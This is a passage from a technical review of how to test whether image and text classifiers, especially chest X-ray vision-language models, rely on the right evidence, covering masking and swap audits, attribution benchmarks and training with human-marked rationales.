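A high flip rate shows that a model uses the image, but not that it uses the right part. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of X-rays with a collapsed lung show a tube and 5% of the others do. A model that relies only on tubes would answer "Yes" for 80% of the replacement X-rays with a collapsed lung and "No" for 95% of those without one. Its premium would be 80 + 95 − 100 = 75, far higher than that of any system in the study, even though it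 doesn't use the lung at all.

Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the replacement X-rays only on the label, so the other findings, the devices and the angle of the X-ray could all differ. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) describes an audit that swaps in a similar-looking image with a different correct answer. This leaves fewer differences for a model to respond to, though one X-ray can still show a tube that the other doesn't.

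### Hiding the region that a radiologist marked

To test whether an answer depends on the right part of the X-ray, Lotfinia and colleagues used the 452 questions for which radiologists had drawn a box around the finding. They covered the box with a black rectangle and asked the question again. Because any black rectangle might disturb a model, they also tried one of the same size elsewhere in the picture. Again they counted only answers that had been correct at first:

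- **Causal grounding rate (CGR):** the share of answers that change when the rectangle covers the marked region
- **Irrelevant-mask stability (IS):** the share of answers that stay the same when the rectangle is elsewhere
- **Grounding specificity premium (GSP):** CGR − (100 − IS)

MedGemma-1.5-4B answered 373 of the questions correctly. Hiding the marked region changed 125 of those answers, a grounding rate of 33.5%. With the rectangle in the corner farthest from the box, 94.4% of the answers stayed the same. The premium is therefore

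33.5 − (100 − 94.4) = 27.9

The corner of a chest X-ray is an easy control because it seldom contains anything relevant to the question. The researchers therefore also placed the rectangle in an anatomically matched position, usually the mirror image of the box on the other side of the chest. With the rectangle there, only 84.7% of MedGemma's answers stayed the same, and the premium fell to 33.5 − (100 − 84.7) = 18.2.

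| System | CGR | IS, corner | IS, matched | GSP, corner | GSP, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 94.4 | 84.7 | 27.9 | 18.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 97.0 | 90.4 | 27.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 90.2 | 86.5 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| Vision-only reference | 6.3 | 99.1 | 97.2 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 40.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 | −4.0 | −8.0 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

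Some premiums differ slightly from what the formula gives for the printed rates, because of rounding and because the researchers calculated them only from questions that a system answered under every condition.

Mistral's results show why the control is necessary. It has the highest grounding rate in the table, but it changed its answer even more often when the rectangle was in an irrelevant place. Its rates come from only 25 correct answers, so they are very uncertain.

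The true effect of hiding the evidence probably lies between the two premiums. The corner rectangle hides too little to be a fair comparison, while the mirrored one may hide real evidence when a disease affects both lungs. Edema (fluid in the lung tissue) often affects both lungs, and the vision-language models that used the image kept only 42.4% to 66.7% of their correct answers for it under the matched rectangle.

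The rates also varied widely between findings. For enlarged hearts, hiding the marked region changed 48.0% of Gemma's correct answers but only 3.0% of Qwen's. For a collapsed part of the lung (atelectasis), Gemma was the only system using the image whose answers changed at all. A hospital that wanted to use a model for one disease would not see these differences in the model's overall average.

Gemma changed 72.1% of its correct answers on X-rays taken from back to front, but only 21.0% on those taken from front to back. Hospitals mostly use front-to-back X-rays for sicker patients at the bedside, so the model may rely less on the marked evidence in the patients who most need a correct reading. But the two groups also had different mixes of findings, and the researchers didn't adjust for that.

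Counting changed answers is a crude way to measure dependence. If hiding a region lowers the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.60, the answer stays the same and the test records no dependence on the region. A fall from 0.55 to 0.45 is much smaller but changes the answer. The models were less confident, on average, in the correct answers that changed. Qwen's mean confidence was 82.3% for those and 93.5% for the ones that stayed the same. Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that high confidence doesn't indicate reliance on the marked region. That is correct as practical advice, but part of the pattern may arise because uncertain answers are easier to change.

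### The puzzle of the vision-only reference

The vision-only reference did best on the questions that need the image, and it outperformed each vision-language model on the questions they shared. It also had the highest flip rate under the opposite-label swap. Yet hiding the marked region changed only 27 of its 430 correct answers (6.3%). Its answers must still have depended on the X-rays, because they were its only input.

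One explanation is that the model's evidence was spread across the picture. RAD-DINO summarises the whole X-ray as 768 numbers, and covering one part may not change them enough to change an answer. Diseases also leave signs outside the marked region. For enlarged hearts, hiding that region changed only 1.0% of the model's correct answers, but the covering rectangle may reveal the answer, since a box drawn to fit a large heart is also large. The same problem affected Bissoto and colleagues' largest black boxes.

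In 176 of the 452 cases, the radiologists had drawn more than one box for the finding, and the rectangle covered only one of them. The uncovered boxes explain little of the low rate, which was still only 7.4% in cases with a single box. Gemma's rate rose from 29.8% to 37.6% when only single-box cases were counted, so the uncovered boxes mattered for some models.

The less welcome explanation is that the classifiers relied on a shortcut, such as tubes or signs that a technician had taken the X-ray at the bedside. A classifier that did this could do well on these questions, and its output could change a lot after swaps but hardly at all when a rectangle covered the disease. Memorising the training images is an unlikely cause, because on the mixed questions the classifiers did slightly worse on X-rays used in their training (61.9% balanced accuracy) than on the rest (66.9%).

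The swaps and rectangles can't show whether a classifier uses spread-out evidence or a shortcut. Testing the classifiers separately on patients with and without tubes, as in the subgroup tests described earlier, would help. Hiding everything except the marked region would also help, since a classifier that relied on a tube elsewhere should then lose its accuracy.

### How radiologists answered the altered X-rays

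Lotfinia and colleagues also gave some of the questions to radiologists. Two of them read 200 X-rays, half with the finding in question and half without. In separate sessions, they also read versions of the X-rays with the finding in which black rectangles covered parts of the image. When a rectangle hid the region they needed, they were to give their best judgement from the rest of the image.

Hiding the marked region changed 38.4% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13.3% of the other's. For the three vision-language models that used the image, it changed between 20.5% and 27.7% of correct answers on the same X-rays. A rate of 25% therefore isn't evidence that a model reasons badly. Radiologists can often infer a hidden finding from what remains visible.

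Inaccurate boxes were part of the problem. One radiologist judged that only 50 of the 100 boxes covered the main location of the finding. On those 50 X-rays, the radiologists' rates rose to 62.2% and 24.4%, while the models' rates were between 18.9% and 35.9%. In a separate sample of 120 boxes, two radiologists approved 58 and 47. If half the boxes miss the main evidence, a low grounding rate can't show that a model relied on the wrong thing. The inaccuracy would also distort any overlap score based on these boxes.

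Another weakness of the comparison is that the rectangles appeared only on X-rays with the finding, so a radiologist who noticed this could have answered "Yes" without examining the image. That would make the human rates too low. A better design would also put rectangles on X-rays without the finding.

The two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0% on this balanced set, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. These results contradict the abstract of the paper's June version, which reported that a text-only model's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from a radiologist's. An unbalanced set of questions can easily make a model look that accurate. On a second set of 80 X-rays, all of which showed the finding, LLaVA-Med scored 100% by always answering "Yes", and the best of three radiologists scored 81.3%.

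### Painting the finding out of the picture

Black rectangles don't occur naturally in X-rays, so Xiong and colleagues instead used RadEdit, a model that repaints part of an X-ray according to a written instruction. Their benchmark, MedGround-Bench, keeps only cases that pass the three checks described earlier: the answer must be correct, change when RadEdit paints out the finding, and stay the same when RadEdit repaints the background. They repainted the background twice, once with an instruction to remove the finding and once with an instruction to remove any abnormality, and the answer had to stay the same both times.

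The benchmark draws on 6,170 questions from three X-ray collections. Putting each question to six vision-language models gave 37,020 question-model pairs. Of these, 1,880 (about 5%) passed when the models answered directly, and 2,060 passed when the models reasoned step by step first. The benchmark's 3,940 samples combine both sets of passing pairs.

Most of the correct answers failed the checks. On ImaGenome, one of the three collections, Gemma3-4B answered 84.7% of the questions correctly but passed the checks on only 3.0%. Every question asked about a finding that was present, so a model inclined to say "Yes" would get most of them right without using the X-ray, like the text-only model in the other study. MedGemma-1.5-4B did better, with 24% of its correct direct answers passing on ImaGenome, 8% on VinDr-CXR and 9% on PadChest-GR.

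The answers that failed may still be right for the right reasons, because a model may use good evidence outside the boxes and change its answer when RadEdit repaints that evidence. Xiong and colleagues give the example of the ratio of heart width to chest width, a standard sign of an enlarged heart that can't be read from the heart alone. A model that uses this ratio may fail the checks even though a radiologist would give the same reason.

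The 11 existing attribution methods located the marked region poorly, even though the surviving cases should be easy because the answer demonstrably depends on that region. The table gives the average IoU, in percent, when the models answered directly, for four of these methods and for MedFocus, a new method by the same team.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
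| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

As noted earlier, gradient-weighted attention covered the experts' boxes almost completely by marking far too much. That also gave it the highest IoU of the existing methods on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR. When a method's region S contains the whole of the experts' region G, the pixels in both sets are just G and the pixels in either set are just S, so

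IoU = |G| / |S| = precision

Its IoU and precision were the same in all three collections, apart from rounding, as they are whenever the marked region S covers all of the experts' boxes. If S is the entire picture, both equal the share of the picture inside the boxes, and anyone could get that score without looking at the X-ray. A method that covered every box by drawing slightly larger ones would have high precision. This method's precision was 7.7% on VinDr-CXR, so it marked about 13 times the area of the evidence.

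Gradient-weighted attention marks nearly the whole picture, which makes it a useful baseline for the other methods. Its average IoU over all 1,880 samples is 26.3%. To make the comparison fairer, Xiong and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for three of the other methods on a small set of other questions. This raised Integrated Gradients from 13.2% to 26.4% and occlusion from 20.4% to 25.8%, which is only about as good as the baseline.

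### How MedFocus works, and how far to trust its scores

MedFocus uses interventions to produce an attribution. It divides the X-ray into 11 anatomical regions, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, by matching it to a normal X-ray on which the regions are known. It covers the box around each region in black, one at a time, and also covers four pairs of regions, such as both lungs together. For each region c it calculates how much less likely the model's original output has become:

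Δ_c = Σₜ max(0, log p(yₜ | original X-ray) − log p(yₜ | X-ray without c))

where yₜ is the t-th token of the output and each probability also takes into account the question and the tokens before it. The region with the largest Δ is the attribution. If the output is the single token "Yes" and hiding the left lung lowers its probability from 0.90 to 0.30, then Δ is log 3, or about 1.10. Unlike the causal grounding rate, this measure gives a region credit even if the answer stays the same. If the output keeps at least 75% of its original probability whichever region the software hides, MedFocus reports the whole image, because no single region seems to matter.

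MedFocus had an average IoU of 37.9% for direct answers, with a precision of 45.4% and a recall of 77.7%. This is clearly better than marking nearly everything, and its IoU was the highest in all three collections.

However, the same team built the method and the benchmark, and the two have a lot in common. The benchmark keeps cases in which altering a region changes the answer, and MedFocus searches for the region whose removal changes the output most. MedFocus also takes its 11 regions from ImaGenome, one of the benchmark's three sources, and it did best on that source. On VinDr-CXR, where it had no such advantage, it was barely ahead of occlusion (14.9% against 13.6%), and its precision was lower (16.0% against 22.1%). Whole anatomical regions are too coarse for a small nodule. In one example with such a nodule, MedFocus marked broad areas of lung for every model tested.

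The team also checked whether MedFocus was responding to the black boxes themselves. On a subset of the samples, the average probability of the original answer was 0.22 when the region MedFocus had chosen was hidden, and 0.57 when a region of the same size on the opposite side of the picture was hidden. This is good evidence that the content mattered, but the gap exaggerates how much. MedFocus chooses the region with the largest effect, so that region will tend to do better than one chosen by position even if the effects differ only by chance. A fairer check would choose the region using one way of hiding it and measure the effect using another.

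### Where interventions mislead

Models can respond to the strangeness of an altered image instead of the missing evidence. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the vision-language models that used the image answered "No" to every question about a finding, so their accuracy was simply the share of questions whose correct answer was "No". This result doesn't show whether a model had looked for pneumonia and found none or had recognised that the picture wasn't an X-ray. That is a good reason to prefer swaps, which use real X-rays.

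Repainting a region looks more natural than covering it with a black box, but the editing model may leave part of the finding behind or accidentally change something else. When Xiong and colleagues replaced the black boxes in MedFocus with RadEdit repainting, the average IoU fell from 37.9% to 32.3%. They take this to mean that black boxes give a stronger signal, perhaps because they remove everything in the region, whereas repainting removes only what the editor identifies as disease. Repainting is also not widely available. They chose chest X-rays because no other kind of medical image had both expert markings and a public editor that could change one region at a time.

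Redundant evidence causes the opposite error, as with the film review that makes the same point twice. If a patient has fluid around both lungs and a model needs to detect it on only one side, hiding one side at a time leaves the answer at "Yes", but hiding both changes it to "No". MedFocus handles this particular case by covering both lungs together.

An analyst can't test every combination of regions in an image. Zech and colleagues divided X-rays into 49 regions, which gives 49 single regions to hide, 1,176 pairs, and more than 500 trillion combinations in all. Many of those regions were each enough for their network to identify the hospital, so hiding them singly or in pairs would have revealed almost nothing. Hiding all but one region showed that the remaining region was enough. An analyst should therefore remove the suspected cue to test whether the answer depends on it, and also remove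 nearly everything else to test whether the cue is enough. These tests correspond to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two measures that DeYoung and colleagues used for text.

Either a person or software can choose which part of the input to change. If a person marks the part, the test is only as good as the marking. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a method called CLEAR that uses software. For each phrase in a model's written answer, CLEAR uses a second model to find the matching region of the image, disrupts that region and asks the question again. If the second model finds the wrong region, the phrase may stay in the answer even though the first model relied on the image for it. CLEAR therefore treats the region only as a candidate, and disrupts the whole image when it can't find one.

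Removing only what a radiologist marks or what the answer mentions would leave a source tag or a pen mark untested, because no radiologist would mark it and the answer would not mention it. Heatmaps are useful here despite their errors, since a false lead only means running one more test. If a heatmap highlights the corner of an X-ray, the analyst can cover the corner and see whether the answer changes.

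## Training models to use the evidence that humans mark

If covering the corner of an X-ray changes a model's answer, its developer has found a fault but still has to fix it. Training on new X-rays in which the corner no longer predicts the diagnosis would help, but these may be expensive or impossible to get. A cheaper fix is to use human markings during training and penalize the model for relying on anything a person has ruled out. This usually increases the overlap between the model's explanations and the human markings. Whether it gives the model better reasons is much less certain, because some of the reported benefits also appear when the markings are random.

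### The "right for the right reasons" loss

Training adjusts a network's numbers to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. The loss that Ross and colleagues proposed in 2017 has three terms:

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

- **Prediction error:** yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct class for input n and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives to that class. The term is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability.
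- **Penalty on reasons:** A_nd is 1 if a person marked part d of input n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative is the gradient of the model's log probabilities with respect to that part.
- **Weight decay:** θᵢ are the network's adjustable numbers, and this term keeps them small.

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ scale the last two terms. Suppose again that every malignant lesion in a collection has an irregular border (b = 1) and a pen mark (m = 1), and no benign lesion has either. A small classifier calculates z = w₁b + w₂m − 3 and uses the logistic function to convert z into a probability of cancer. Any two weights that add up to 6 give malignant lesions a probability of 0.95 and benign ones 0.05. A dermatologist labels the pen mark as irrelevant.

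| Weight on border | Weight on pen mark | Prediction error per photograph | Penalty on reasons (before λ₁) | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 36 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 7.4 | 18 |
| 0 | 6 | 0.05 | 29.5 | 36 |

The prediction error is the same in every row, so minimising it does not steer the classifier towards the border over the other cue. Weight decay slightly favours using both cues equally, because that makes the sum of squared weights smallest. Only the penalty on reasons favours the first row.

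Ross and colleagues chose not to reward large gradients in the relevant parts of the input, because a good model's gradients can be small even there when it is confident of its answer, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. They penalized gradients in the parts marked as irrelevant rather than deleting those parts, since people's markings may be imprecise.

λ₁ is hard to choose. Developers normally pick such constants by accuracy on held-out data, but held-out data from the same source contain the same shortcut, so a model that uses it scores higher. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are of similar size. If λ₁ is much larger than that, the prediction error has little effect on training and the model does no better than guessing.

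They tested the loss on handwritten digits with a decoy, a small grey square in a random corner. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training pictures (255 − 25 × digit, so 180 for a 3 and 80 for a 7) but was random in the test pictures. A small network that scored 96% on ordinary test digits scored 99.6% on the decoy training pictures and only 55% on the decoy test pictures. When they marked the squares as irrelevant and added the penalty, test accuracy returned to its level on ordinary digits.

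This is good evidence because it comes from accuracy on pictures where the cue no longer works. But the case is easy, since the experimenters knew exactly where the decoy was in every picture and it never touched the digit.

The method can work with few markings. Ross and colleagues trained a network on tiny coloured pictures that either of two rules could classify, and switched it from one rule to the other by annotating about 5% of the training set. Fifty annotated pictures, or 0.2%, were enough if every training batch included some of them.

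For cases where nobody knows the right reasons, they proposed training a series of models. Each new model is penalized for large gradients wherever the earlier ones had them, and an expert then chooses among the results. On the decoy digits, the second model recovered the ordinary accuracy without any human marking. Some later models relied on the squares again, however, so the expert's choice matters.

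### Scientists correct a plant-disease model

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) have a person correct the model during training, which they call explanatory interactive learning. The person sees a prediction and its explanation and corrects either one, and training continues with the correction.

Their main case was a network that sorted sugar beet leaves into healthy ones and ones infected with a fungus. It used hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than a photograph, and reached a balanced accuracy of 99%. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots, so a classifier that relied on spots alone could reach at most about 75%. The researchers found the score suspicious, even though hyperspectral images may show signs of disease that people can't see. Heatmaps showed that the network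 was using the agar, the gel the leaf samples lay on.

They marked the background as irrelevant and retrained the network with a modified version of Ross and colleagues' loss. The modified loss penalises gradients at the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM computes them, instead of at the pixels. They also tested the networks on images whose background they had replaced with a uniform average.

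| Test images | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 89% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, background replaced with the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background replaced with the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

In the last row, the uncorrected network did no better than chance. The corrected network lost a few points on the original images, as expected when a network no longer uses a useful cue, but it did far better without the agar. Its accuracy still fell from 95% to 82% in the last row, so either it still relied partly on the background or the artificial background disturbed it. With ordinary photographs, the researchers could not fully eliminate decisions based on the background.

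They also retrained a network that had learned to rely on the source tag in PASCAL VOC horse pictures, a cue that Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered. Its heatmaps stopped highlighting the tag, and its accuracy on five classes fell from 78% to 73%. This is weaker evidence than the leaf experiment. The drop in accuracy could mean that the network stopped using a useful cue, or only that the penalty made it worse, and the training directly rewarded cleaner heatmaps. Pasting the tag onto a car, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, would have been a better check.

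The same study also tests a correction that changes the training data instead of the loss. When a person marks a part of a picture that the model wrongly used, the software makes copies of the picture with that part randomized and the label unchanged. On pictures of clothing with a decoy square, test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one altered copy of each training picture, and 85% with three. The gradient penalty also reached 85%. The corrections came from a simulated annotator that found every irrelevant part and made no mistakes. Altered copies work for any kind of model. They also have an advantage for checking the result, because nothing in the training rewards a better-looking heatmap.

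### Yes-or-no judgments of heatmaps

Outlining the relevant region in thousands of pictures is slow. *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations* (Lee, Payani and Chau, 2024) introduced CRAYON, a method in which people only judge whether a heatmap highlights the right thing. For photographs of birds, they answered the question "Is the strong highlight mainly on the bird?" Two people judged each picture, and the software used their judgment only if they agreed. Across three datasets, 5,893 people took part.

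Let M be the original model's heatmap for a picture and M′ the heatmap of the model during retraining, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. CRAYON adds one of two terms to the prediction error:

- After two yeses: Σ M′(1 − M), which grows when the new heatmap highlights pixels that the old one didn't
- After two noes: Σ M′M, which grows when the new heatmap highlights the same pixels as the old one

A "no" therefore only teaches the model to avoid the region that the old heatmap highlighted. If that region was the water to the left of a duck, a new heatmap on the water to the right would bring the second term to zero just as well as one on the duck. The model has to learn where to look from the pictures with two yeses and from the prediction error. CRAYON is also subject to the leniency that Zhao and colleagues measured, since a person may accept a heatmap that covers both the duck and a lot of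 water.

Another version deletes units in the network's second-to-last layer that respond mainly to irrelevant things, then retrains the last layer. To find those units, people look at the three image patches that activate each unit most. In the bird classifier, this removed 1,034 units.

The bird dataset is a good test because its designers made the background a reliable clue to the type of bird in the training set but not in the test set. In training, 4,555 of the 4,795 birds are waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. A model that used only the background would be right 95% of the time in training and 50% of the time in the test. Lee and colleagues report that CRAYON outperformed 12 other methods on their three datasets, including methods that need detailed outlines. For the largest dataset, yes-or-no judgments on 10% of the training pictures were enough. Outlines contain more information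 than these judgments, so this result suggests that the older methods made poor use of the outlines.

### Similar gains from random regions

The most damaging evidence against this kind of training comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a photograph. Models often base their answers on the wording of the question. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this because the common answers in its training set differ from those in its test set. Two training methods, HINT and SCR, use human evidence to make a model more sensitive to the relevant regions of the photograph, and both improved accuracy on VQA-CPv2 by 8 to 10 percentage points.

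In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with bad evidence. In one version they reversed the human scores, so the least relevant regions counted as the most relevant. In another they gave each region a fixed random score, and in a third they drew new random scores on every pass through the data. They averaged each result over five runs.

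| Evidence used in training | HINT, test accuracy | SCR, test accuracy | HINT, training accuracy | SCR, training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 40.1% | 40.1% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% | 73.9% | 75.9% |
| Human, reversed | 48.0% | 49.2% | 71.2% | 75.7% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% | 71.9% | 69.6% |

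The human evidence made no detectable difference to test accuracy. Training accuracy fell sharply in all four versions, which suggests that the extra term acts as regularization. On this explanation, the term stops the model from fitting the training data so closely, and the model loses what it had learned about which answers were common there. To test this, Shrestha and colleagues replaced the human evidence with a term that always pushes the scores of all answers towards zero, whether the model is right or wrong. With this term applied to just 1% of the training data, the model reached 48.9% test accuracy.

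The breakdown by type of question supports their explanation. On yes-or-no questions, "no" was the more common answer in training and "yes" was more common in the test, so a model could raise its accuracy by saying "no" less often. With human evidence, SCR's accuracy on these questions rose from 41.1% to 70.3%. On questions about numbers, where a model has to find and count objects, it fell from 12.0% to 11.5%.

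On a related dataset in which the common answers stay the same, HINT and SCR lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. If the models had learned better reasons, their accuracy should not have fallen.

Although the totals were equal, human evidence did better on the remaining, more open questions, where SCR scored 48.0% with human evidence and 45.1% with random scores, against a baseline of 47.2%. Random scores made up the difference on yes-or-no questions. With HINT the difference on open questions was only 0.6 points, so this advantage should be treated with caution, but open questions are where one would expect looking at the right region to help.

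Training on human evidence improved overlap slightly. The correlation between HINT's sensitivity scores and people's attention maps rose from 0.01 to 0.10, though training on random scores raised it to about 0.05. Even after training on human evidence, the region that mattered most to the model was not among the three most relevant regions in 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's. An advocate of such training could fairly reply that HINT and SCR never made models use the marked regions as intended, so their failure is weak evidence about a model that does.

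### When supervision might help

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) reply in this way in *VisFIS*. They used human evidence to train question-answering models to answer correctly from the important regions alone, be uncertain when those regions were missing, keep their answers when the unimportant regions changed, and produce explanations that matched the human ones. Accuracy improved both on data like the training data and on data with different common answers. They also found that predictions were more accurate when explanations were both plausible (matching the human marking) and faithful (showing what the model depends on), but not when they were only plausible.

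Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, attribute the earlier negative result to flawed data. Many question-answering models receive a numerical description of the picture from another program, and that description is often wrong or incomplete. If it leaves out the colour of a ball, training the model to use the ball can't help it answer a question about the colour. Reich and Schultz show that methods of this kind can be much more effective when the input contains the relevant information. The earlier result is therefore limited as evidence against training models to use what humans mark.

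### Corrected heatmaps and performance on new data

In medicine, expert outlines are more precise and the images reach the network directly. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) expected that correcting a model's heatmaps would make it work better on new data. They first tested this on artificial pictures containing one or two crosses and a small box whose position indicated the answer. They reversed the box's position in the test pictures, so a model that relied on it would always be wrong.

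An ordinary network did just that, with an AUC of 0. The researchers then tried several ways of using outlines of the crosses. Two penalised gradients outside the outline, one of them with Ross and colleagues' loss. Another, their own, compared the network's internal numbers for the full picture with those for a copy in which the pixels outside the outline were shuffled:

loss = prediction error + λ‖o(masked picture) − o(full picture)‖

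where o is the output of one of the network's layers. The second term is zero when shuffling the background makes no difference to that layer. All of these methods moved the heatmaps away from the box and improved performance, although the two gradient penalties made training unstable and never reached the best results. On these pictures, models with higher IoU also had higher AUC.

A control network trained only on pictures with shuffled backgrounds was an exception. It also did well on the reversed test pictures, but its heatmaps still highlighted the box, even though it had never had a chance to learn a link between the box and the correct answer. Someone who judged this network by its heatmaps would have rejected it despite its good test results.

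The researchers also built two tasks from real scans in public medical datasets, in which the disease was correlated with the hospital or with the angle of the X-ray, and changed that correlation in the test data. Training with the expert's outlines still improved performance on the changed data, but there was no longer a strong relationship between how far a model's heatmaps moved towards the outlines and how well the model did on that data.

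Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalization may not be confined to particular regions of the image. That fits Zech and colleagues' finding that most regions of an X-ray were enough to identify the hospital. If the scanner affects every pixel in a recognizable way, penalizing the network for using pixels outside the expert's outline removes only some of those cues, and the network can still identify the hospital from the lung. Its heatmap would then lie entirely within the outline even though the network was relying on the scanner's effect on the image.

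### Supervised attention and hate speech

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) trains a text classifier on the posts and highlighted words in the HateXplain dataset, whose annotators agreed only moderately. The classifier is based on BERT, a language model with 12 layers, each containing 12 sets of attention weights called heads. The researchers added a term to the loss that measures the squared difference between the attention of one head in layer 8 and the highlighted words. A weight, α, sets how much this term counts.

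| α | IOU F1 | Token F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.019 | 0.122 | 0.684 |
| 0.05 | 0.397 | 0.540 | 0.679 |
| 1 | 0.503 | 0.619 | 0.689 |
| 10 | 0.537 | 0.648 | 0.695 |
| 100 | 0.572 | 0.678 | 0.700 |

The smallest weight raised IOU F1 about twentyfold, while accuracy stayed about the same. At the largest weight, accuracy was 1.6 points above the baseline, compared with a variation of about 0.7 points between repeated runs at α = 10. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the model's reasons stayed the same, as the border and pen mark example shows. But a classifier with 144 heads can easily match the annotators in one head and keep using the others as before. The researchers got nearly the same overlap whichever head in the layer they trained, which suggests that almost any head can be trained to match the annotators' evidence, whether or not the classifier relies on it.

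Only one of the two measures supports the paper's claim that its explanations are more faithful. At α = 10, sufficiency improved to −0.013 from the 0.057 previously reported for ordinary BERT attention, but comprehensiveness was slightly worse, at 0.417 compared with 0.447. Faithfulness results across the sweep over α would show whether the highlighted words come to matter more as overlap rises, but the paper doesn't report them.

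Even the gain in overlap depends on the measure. On AUPRC, the supervised model scored 0.753 and ordinary BERT attention 0.778.

A model's explanations can also match people's less well for some groups than for others, which an average can hide. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, sorted HateXplain posts by the group they target, such as women, refugees or Jewish people. They measured the gap as the difference between the highest and lowest average AUPRC among eight groups. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with and without two additions: a term that trains the model to predict which words annotators highlighted, and adversarial training, which removes information about the targeted group from the model's internal representation.

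| Training | Macro-F1 | Agreement with annotators (AUPRC) | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.724 | 0.55 | 0.058 |
| With highlighted words | 0.732 | 0.58 | 0.052 |
| With adversarial training | 0.735 | 0.56 | 0.036 |
| With both | 0.739 | 0.59 | 0.030 |

Training on human evidence raised the overall agreement between the model's Integrated Gradients attributions and the words people marked. It hardly narrowed the gap in agreement between posts about different groups, which shrank mainly with adversarial training. A platform that trains on highlighted words therefore can't assume that its explanations will be equally plausible to moderators for posts about every group.

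These differences are small, and Talukdar and colleagues trained each model only once. Their tables are also inconsistent. The model with highlighted words and no adversarial training has a macro-F1 of 0.732 in one table and 0.754 in another, and in the second table adversarial training lowers performance instead of raising it. The averages are least reliable for refugees and Caucasians, the groups with the fewest posts. A low score for a group may also reflect inconsistent highlighting by the annotators. Talukdar and colleagues accept that better agreement doesn't show that a model depends on the highlighted words.

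Unlike the attention head in Eilertsen and colleagues' classifier, Integrated Gradients was not part of the training objective in this study, so the rise from 0.55 to 0.58 is more informative than its size suggests.

### Overlap as a training target

Overlap is evidence of right reasons only if models with shortcuts score lower than models without them. Training for overlap weakens that difference, because it pushes both kinds of model towards a high score. In the earlier illustration, 30 of 100 models used a shortcut, and high overlap lowered the probability of a shortcut from 0.30 to 0.16. Suppose developers train all the models for overlap, and 95% of them now score high whether or not they use a shortcut. Then

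P(shortcut | high overlap) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.30

The training may have fixed some of the faulty models. If it fixed half of them, 15 would remain faulty. The probability would then be about 0.18 (15 of 85) if the fixed models are left out, or 0.15 (15 of 100) if they count as sound.

The models that training corrected belong with the sound ones, so 0.15 is the figure to use. But a developer can't tell from a high overlap score whether training corrected any models.

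A model can satisfy the training target and still rely on the wrong evidence. The toy network used to explain Integrated Gradients has a gradient of zero at an input of 2, so Ross and colleagues' loss would not penalise the network for using that input, although removing it would change the output from 1 to 0. A text classifier can reproduce the annotators' highlights in one head and use the rest to classify the text. An image classifier can replace a misleading cue outside the human-drawn outline with another inside it, such as the glare spot on a lesion. Checking how well heatmaps overlap with outlines on new photographs doesn't help, because it shows only that the model has learned to produce the right heatmaps for those too.

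The most informative test is accuracy on data in which the shortcut is absent or reversed, such as the decoy digits with random squares or the leaves without agar. Developers should also report ordinary accuracy, as Shrestha and colleagues recommend, because a model that improves on the shortcut test but loses much of its ordinary accuracy may only have stopped favoring common answers.

Such a gain still doesn't show that the human markings caused it. To test that, developers need to train a second model in the same way with random markings. This takes one more training run and no annotation, and it would have exposed the problem with HINT and SCR from the start.

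Interventions also remain useful if the model wasn't trained on them. A model trained on pictures with shuffled backgrounds will probably pass a test that shuffles the background, so the tester should swap in real backgrounds. The same caution applies to comprehensiveness and sufficiency when a method like VisFIS has trained the model for something close to them. An attribution method that wasn't used in training is a weaker check, because two methods based on gradients can miss the same problems. Overlap itself keeps most of its value if the developer repaired the model with altered copies of the data.

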